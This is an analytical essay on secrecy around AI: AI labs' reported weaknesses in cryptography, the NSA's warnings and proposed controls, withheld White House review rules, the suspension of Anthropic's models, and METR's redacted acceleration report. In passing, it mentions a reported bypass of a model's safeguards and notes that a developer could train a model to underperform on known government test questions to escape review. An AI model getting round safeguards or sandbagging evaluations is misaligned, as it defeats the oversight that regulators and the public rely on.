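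Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered the bounty for the origin of the elliptic-curve seeds, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of these curves, was broken. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA are affected.

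Together, these clues are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may all come from the same guidance and a few private briefings. Sen notes in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* that the guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken. It lists many algorithms that the government has not approved for its most sensitive systems and suggests larger versions of established ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

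Schneier also noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people, and may call an algorithm broken if an attack needs fewer steps than its designers intended, even if nobody can carry it out. For example, the best known attack on P-256 was supposed to need about 2^128 steps. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would take 40,000 years to complete an attack of 2^100 steps, but two weeks for one of 2^80. Nobody has published the actual number of steps. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

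### Where the accounts conflict

On December 2 the NSA warned of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In that day's joint statement, the NSA and the other agencies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. These statements can both be true. For example, if an attack took a large data center two weeks per key, it would be useless to most criminals but valuable to a state with a few important targets. The joint wording also does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people have read too much into the warnings and calls the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency.

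Organizations' actions are better evidence of how serious they think the weaknesses are. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to replace their own cryptography but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, although the US and British authorities had set a goal of early 2031. Paying for a faster change suggests that these companies take the threat seriously, though Cloudflare's customers may also expect it to act quickly whatever the danger.

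Accounts also conflict on whether the research has stopped. Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused it at the NSA's request, while VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all did. According to a Financial Times report, summarized in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency asked the companies only to confine the work to small teams that coordinate closely with it. The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), wrote that the companies appeared to confirm that they were still running encryption tests.

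AFP's evidence is weak. It quoted a sentence about the harm of slowing research as the companies' own, although the companies had attributed the argument to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The companies said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but did not say whether they had done so since the request. They could have stopped looking for new attacks and still be testing each new model. Those tests could reveal more weaknesses, since the companies found these ones that way.

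### Exploiting a weakness or getting it fixed

A government that learns of a weakness in a cryptographic method can use it to read other countries' messages or help everyone replace the method. The NSA has reasons to want both, because its mathematicians work for both its signals intelligence and cybersecurity missions. If its own country also uses the method, the NSA cannot fully do both, because a public warning would also reach its targets.

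The US government has a procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board of officials from intelligence, defense and civilian agencies. The board weighs the flaw's usefulness for spying and law enforcement against the harm to companies, citizens and allies if someone else exploits it. The government then either tells the product's maker about the flaw or keeps it secret for a time.

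Soghoian argues that the process favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. It suits a bug that one company can patch in its own product. When the weakness is mathematical, there is no single company to notify, and fixing it means replacing a standard in a huge number of devices. A warning specific enough to make people do this quickly also helps rivals find the weakness.

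Outsiders have trouble checking how the government decides whether to disclose even ordinary bugs. In 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in a popular encryption program that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and used it. The NSA denied this.

The 2026 case differs because companies made the discoveries, so the government could not have kept them to itself without the companies' help. An NSA mathematician who found the same weaknesses would have needed the agency's permission to publish them. Soghoian asks whether the agency had found them earlier, as the designers of the Data Encryption Standard found differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that. If the agency had found them earlier, a warning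 then would have given everyone more time to switch.

### What a second discovery adds

The case for fixing a weakness gets stronger as a rival becomes more likely to find it. Suppose that reading other countries' messages is worth 10 a year to the United States, and that it would lose 40 a year if a rival could read American messages. Fixing the weakness would end both the gain and the risk, so keeping it secret is worthwhile only if the rival has less than a 25% chance of finding it that year. Likewise, in the earlier model, a state loses little by revealing what its rival would probably have discovered anyway.

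A second discovery raises that chance because it suggests the weakness was not very hard to find. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a weakness is easy to find, in which case each capable laboratory has a 60% chance of finding it in a year. Otherwise it is hard to find, and each laboratory has a 5% chance. The officials then observe two laboratories for a year.

| What officials observe | Chance that the weakness is easy | Chance that another laboratory finds it in a year |
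|---|---|---|
| One of the two finds it | 36% | 25% |
| Both find it | 94% | 57% |

In this example, keeping the weakness secret and fixing it are almost equally good after one discovery. The second discovery raises the expected loss from a rival from about 10 to about 23 a year, while the gain from spying stays at 10, so fixing the weakness is clearly better.

The real case is less clear, because Anthropic and OpenAI have similar staff and methods. Their separate discoveries may be weaker evidence of what a laboratory in China would find, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The companies have also not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they found different ones, there must be several, so a rival is less likely to find any particular weakness but quite likely to find at least one. That would also be a reason to replace the older mathematics altogether instead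 of waiting to see which weakness a rival discovers.

None of this requires the companies to publish their methods. A warning to switch protects people who act on it, even if they never learn how the attack works. Separate discovery is therefore a stronger reason for the December 2 warning than for releasing the papers.

### Reasons for withholding the details

According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The fear is reasonable given the laboratories' security record, and it justifies limiting who can see the methods. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. But secrecy cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from making the discovery itself, and the companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

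The best reason for withholding the methods is to give defenders time. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Publishing a practical attack now would put the remaining 30% or so at risk. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wishes people had waited for Anthropic to disclose its lattice work instead of speculating, and stresses that responsible disclosure still matters.

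Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify on these grounds, because defenders cannot tell what to replace first. Suppose a company has 60 systems to upgrade, can upgrade 10 a month, and 12 of them use the weak algorithm. If it knows which algorithm is weak, it can protect those 12 in a little over a month. If it upgrades in random order, it will take more than five months on average to reach the last of the 12. But naming the algorithm would also show attackers where to look. The clues have already made naming it less useful to both defenders and attackers. Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

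The months of private talks also had a drawback. Anyone who sent sensitive messages between the summer and December without knowing about the problem may have added to an adversary's store of recorded traffic, and switching encryption in 2027 will not protect those messages.

Avoiding panic is the weakest of the three reasons, since people panicked anyway. Rumors spread for more than a week before the NSA's warning, and Bitcoin's price fell. The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed Anthropic and others who had kept the lattice result secret for weeks. Mowshowitz replies that such critics wrongly assumed nothing more serious was going on. Soghoian worries that frightened organizations will now rush their upgrades, which costs more and can take important systems offline.

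The lattice result shows how publication can calm people. Once the papers were out, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 eminent cryptographers, explained why the attack was impractical. But the group could reassure people because the result was harmless. By publishing it and withholding the rest, Anthropic also gave outsiders a reason to think the rest was more dangerous.

The government might also want to exploit the weaknesses, but no public evidence shows that this is why anyone withheld the details. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the NSA was already using versions of Anthropic's powerful Mythos model, but the report does not show what the agency used them for. The December 2 warning is some evidence against this motive, because an agency that mainly wanted to read foreign messages would have preferred that its targets not hear about the problem. The evidence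 is not strong, because rumors had already started and many targets will take years to switch. An agency could therefore urge its own side to upgrade and still read the messages of targets that had not yet switched.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Goldwasser is an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Her December 4 Fortune article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. The companies cite her point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she does not think the findings show that current encryption is failing, but she wants organizations to prepare faster and build defenses that can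 adapt.

A pause could still delay an adversary that relies on theft. Suppose China would need 12 months to find a weakness by itself but could steal it 3 months after an American laboratory found it. A pause that prevented the American discovery would then delay China by 9 months. But the companies had already found these weaknesses, so a pause could protect only later improvements.

The lattice papers also support Goldwasser's argument. One of them lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, which two of the new standards depend on, while the other three raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Cryptographers need this information while the world is still installing the replacements. The review panel wants AI companies to share even their failed attacks, including which systems resisted and how much effort the attacks took. If the companies stop this research completely,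 defenders will lose those results too.

### Security clearances and a first look for the NSA

The proposals Reuters reported would give the NSA more control over such research. According to Faisal's summary, people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work would need government security clearances, the NSA would see any significant findings first, and commercial AI users would be less able to search for weaknesses in encryption algorithms.

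Reuters' two sources said the NSA had shared these proposals with AI companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally regulated the spread of American cryptography.

Researchers with clearances would still have a legal duty to protect classified information if they resigned and joined a competitor. At present, as Soghoian understands it, the outside experts who know about the findings have promised to keep quiet and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

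Giving the NSA a first look at a finding could help defenders, because the agency could check it and warn the operators of sensitive systems before word spread. It would also let the agency consider exploiting a weakness before anyone else outside the company knew about it. If the Vulnerabilities Equities Process does not cover mathematical attacks, civilian agencies might not take part in that decision. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence and national security agencies should have a say, because the whole economy depends on the same encryption.

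The proposals would be easiest to apply to the few American companies whose models can find such weaknesses today. They would do little about foreign laboratories, or about people abroad who download a capable model and run it on private computers.

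## Official records of what governments conceal about AI

The NSA's proposals for controlling code-breaking research became public through anonymous sources. But US officials' own orders, memoranda and court papers about AI also show what they advertise, what they withhold and sometimes why.

### A published order and an unpublished framework

The White House published its June 2026 order on advanced AI in full. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get early access. The order says it does not create any mandatory licensing.

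Officials then wrote a framework of detailed rules, and at a meeting on August 4 they told a handful of technology companies that they would not publish it. Semafor reports that officials also planned a public event to promote it, and that people in the industry expected companies that weren't at the meeting to stay away because they knew too little about the framework. Part of the framework leaked on the day of the meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" abilities.

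Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarizes.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it found, but it had to list them and give its legal grounds for withholding them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list.

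| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; confidential business information |

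Hiding the partners' names plausibly helps security, because a spy who wants to steal an unreleased model could use the list to find the partner with the weakest defenses. But the names also come from the companies' confidential customer lists, so the companies would want to hide them even if no foreign rival existed.

The case for withholding the framework itself is less clear. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on August 4. But in October the government cited the national security exemption, which covers only classified information. Officials may have shown it only to company staff with clearances, or they may have classified it after the request arrived, which the rules allow if a senior official takes part in the decision.

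The government gave no security reason for withholding the draft order, its only record on the legal basis for the framework. Officials may have feared a legal challenge, but the withholding is weak evidence of that because governments withhold drafts and legal advice on almost every subject.

### The order against Anthropic's models

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. It said other public models could find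 the same minor software flaws without bypassing safeguards. Both models returned on July 1.

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Withholding them may have been routine. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends private letters of this kind to companies that export chip technology to China, although none had been nearly as broad as this order.

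Others suspected that a grudge motivated the order. The R Street Institute points out that it came during the legal fight over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. But an anonymous White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to ..." as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

If the method for bypassing the safeguards was dangerous, officials had good reason to keep it secret. That doesn't explain why they withheld the legal basis, since the name of a statute wouldn't help an attacker.

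### The NSA and the Super Intelligence Force

In December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime", and that it was not entirely clear why officials keep this quiet. He did not name the models, so they may include Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

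An administration that has disclaimed mandatory licensing might keep a rejection secret because publishing it would be awkward and could help a company that wanted to sue. It might also do so for security, because foreign spies would learn from a published rejection that a dangerous model exists and which company to steal it from. VandeHei's report is consistent with both explanations.

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced this choice, because Clayton oversees the agency.

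The administration is much more open about what it asks companies to do themselves. On December 3 its AI task force met six companies that had signed a public accord, and the White House announced their deadlines. According to CNA, each company agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety, and to aim for a board committee to review its compliance by the end of January.

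### An "AI-first" military with too many secrets

The Pentagon openly promotes its plans for AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. The White House published NSPM-11, its June memorandum on AI in national security. The public text reveals a weakness, since it orders agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their own staff. The White House put the most sensitive matters in a classified annex.

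Green and Long's theory roughly predicts this division. A rival that learns of an ambition doesn't learn which of its own weaknesses to fix, and it may be deterred. Within three weeks of the memorandum, analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai published a study of it, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). But announcing ambitions also helps the Pentagon win money from Congress and recruit engineers, so deterrence may not be the main purpose.

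Officials also admit that they classify too much. On October 5 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot program that will use AI to help classify information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Air Force built the system, called ACME. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions, which make something secret for the first time. Until now, only specially designated officials have made these decisions. Feinberg's memo blames current procedures for incorrect classifications that keep other units from using important data.

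The Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. One person reading a page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 1,200 years to get through it. AI could do it far faster, but if it misjudged one page in 1,000, it would make 140,000 mistakes. Some would expose a plan or a capability, and others would keep harmless pages secret. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security also warned that an adversary could piece together secrets from many declassified fragments, which is the problem with compilations that Neuberger described.

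### China's published plans and hidden flaws

China's government also advertises its ambitions, as in its 2017 plan to become the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. It is more open than the United States about some of its rules for testing models. A technical standard issued by a Chinese standards committee in 2024 requires chatbot developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and requires their models to refuse at least 95% of the questions they should refuse. However, the standard mainly concerns what chatbots say to the public, including about politics, and does not cover cyber weapons.

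Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release the weights of strong models, so foreign governments can download and test them. If Chinese leaders thought their advantage depended on hiding these models, they would probably have stopped the releases. A country that is some months behind has less to lose by publishing its models and can gain users abroad. Neither the weights nor the test rules show how the Chinese army uses the models or what it has discovered with them.

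China controls information about software flaws much more tightly. Under rules from 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. People who know of an unpublished flaw may not tell any foreign organization except the product's maker. The government can use these reports to get flaws fixed, but it could also pass them to its spies. The NSA would have a similar choice if it got a first look at American companies' cryptographic discoveries.

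The difference between open weights and restricted flaws fits the theory that states hide what a rival could counter. But Chinese secrecy is so broad that a refusal to release a document is weak evidence of what it contains. A 2024 revision of the state secrets law also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. If half of all documents had military value, and Chinese agencies withheld 99% of those and 95% of the rest, a refusal would raise the probability that a particular document has military value from 50% to only 51%.

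### Company secrets that help a state

Some secrecy benefits governments that did not request it. From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to passages from METR that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the public must trust METR's judgment more than is ideal.

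Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR was studying. Both are reasons to keep the details from OpenAI as much as from a Chinese laboratory. The redactions may help the United States stay ahead of China, but this is not evidence that Anthropic made them for that purpose.

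Embarrassment is probably not the main reason either. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also published its finding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to protect its commercial secrets.

Companies also keep whole models private. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that Anthropic finished training between July and October, which METR's report calls Models 2, 3 and 4. In a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 because it was specialized for internal work, it was dangerous,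 or releasing it would help competitors.

A foreign government can't test or distill a model it can't use, so the United States benefits whichever of these reasons applies. But the American government may also see less of the model. The 30-day window in the June order comes before a planned release to trusted partners, so a company that keeps a model only for its own use might never have to decide whether to offer the government access.

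### Telling the explanations apart

Officials would rarely admit to some possible motives for secrecy, because Executive Order 13526, the Obama-era order on classification, forbids them to classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition. Outsiders therefore have to infer these motives from patterns in what the government withholds and from whom.

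| Explanation | What fits it so far | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic advantage | Classified cyber tests; hidden names of trusted partners | The harm that officials expected from disclosure, and whether a rival could cause it |
| Trade secrets | Partners' names taken from customer lists; Anthropic's redactions | Companies' requests for confidentiality |
| Fear of public panic | The careful wording of the December cryptography statements | Whether officials release the details once people have had time to prepare |
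| Legal exposure | The withheld draft order; the unpublished basis for the action against Anthropic | The government's legal advice, which a judge could read in private |
| Embarrassment | The unreleased investigation of the Minab school strike | How often officials release successes and failures that are equally sensitive |
| Avoiding oversight | The pause in CAISI's public reports | Whether members of Congress with access to secrets have seen the full documents |
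| Routine | Private export-control letters; the Pentagon's admitted errors | How often officials withhold similar records unrelated to AI |

Suppose the Pentagon releases 15 of its 20 reports of successful AI trials but only 3 of its 20 reports of failures. It could be avoiding embarrassment, or it could be withholding the failures because an enemy can often do more with them than with successes, for example by learning of an object that Maven can't recognize. A fairer test for embarrassment would compare how often the Pentagon releases successes with how often it releases failures it has already fixed.

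Whether Congress can see the framework is probably the most useful test of whether strategic advantage explains the secrecy. Classification is meant to keep information from rivals, and members of the intelligence committees can read classified documents. If officials refused to show the framework even to those members, strategic advantage would be a poor explanation, because a few more readers would add little risk. The dates when officials classified the records would also help. If they classified the framework only after Protect Democracy requested it, they would need to explain what had changed.

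On the present evidence, strategic advantage explains quite well why the government keeps technical details secret, including the NSA's tests and the ways around a model's safeguards. It doesn't easily explain why the government hides its legal authority or the number of models it has stopped. A good security reason for withholding part of a document also doesn't rule out a worse reason for withholding the rest.

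### What secrecy costs, and the case for accepting it

Congress has to decide whether voluntary reviews of AI models are enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this question and notes that developers could decline to take part. Members can't answer it well without knowing how many developers take part or how often the NSA has stopped a model.

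They also need to know how quickly AI is improving. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress was anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before. At those rates, five years of progress at the old pace would take between 1.7 and 3.8 years. At the fastest rate, it would be complete before a law that takes two years to pass and put into effect. METR could not narrow the range even with the full evidence, but other experts might if they could see it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted report.

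Allies have less influence than Congress and may know even less. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else and got no official explanation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's willingness to remove its best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" from foreign use undermined its program to export American AI. A Fortune newsletter, reposted as MEXC's *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026), described panic in Europe about depending on American AI and delight among Chinese open-source developers. Much of this damage came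 from the shutdown, but the secrecy made it harder for allies to judge whether it would happen again.

Outside safety researchers lose the chance to find mistakes because they can't check most of METR's reasoning and have gone without CAISI's reports during the pause. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compares the secret framework to bank regulation in which outside auditors don't know what counts as a violation.

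The security case for secrecy, despite these drawbacks, is strongest for details that others could use directly. A developer that knew the NSA's test questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. A rival that learned what had doubled Anthropic's pace could try to copy it. The Congressional Research Service also warns that federal systems full of sensitive information about models could attract attackers.

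Each additional organization that sees the full evidence adds some risk of a leak. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five organizations and 39% with fifty. This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a much weaker one against showing the full evidence to a few congressional committees and independent evaluators.

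The case for secrecy is weaker still for simple totals. If the NSA announced that it had stopped four models this year, without naming them, Congress would learn that the government was deciding which models companies could release, and a rival would get almost no help in working out what to copy or steal.
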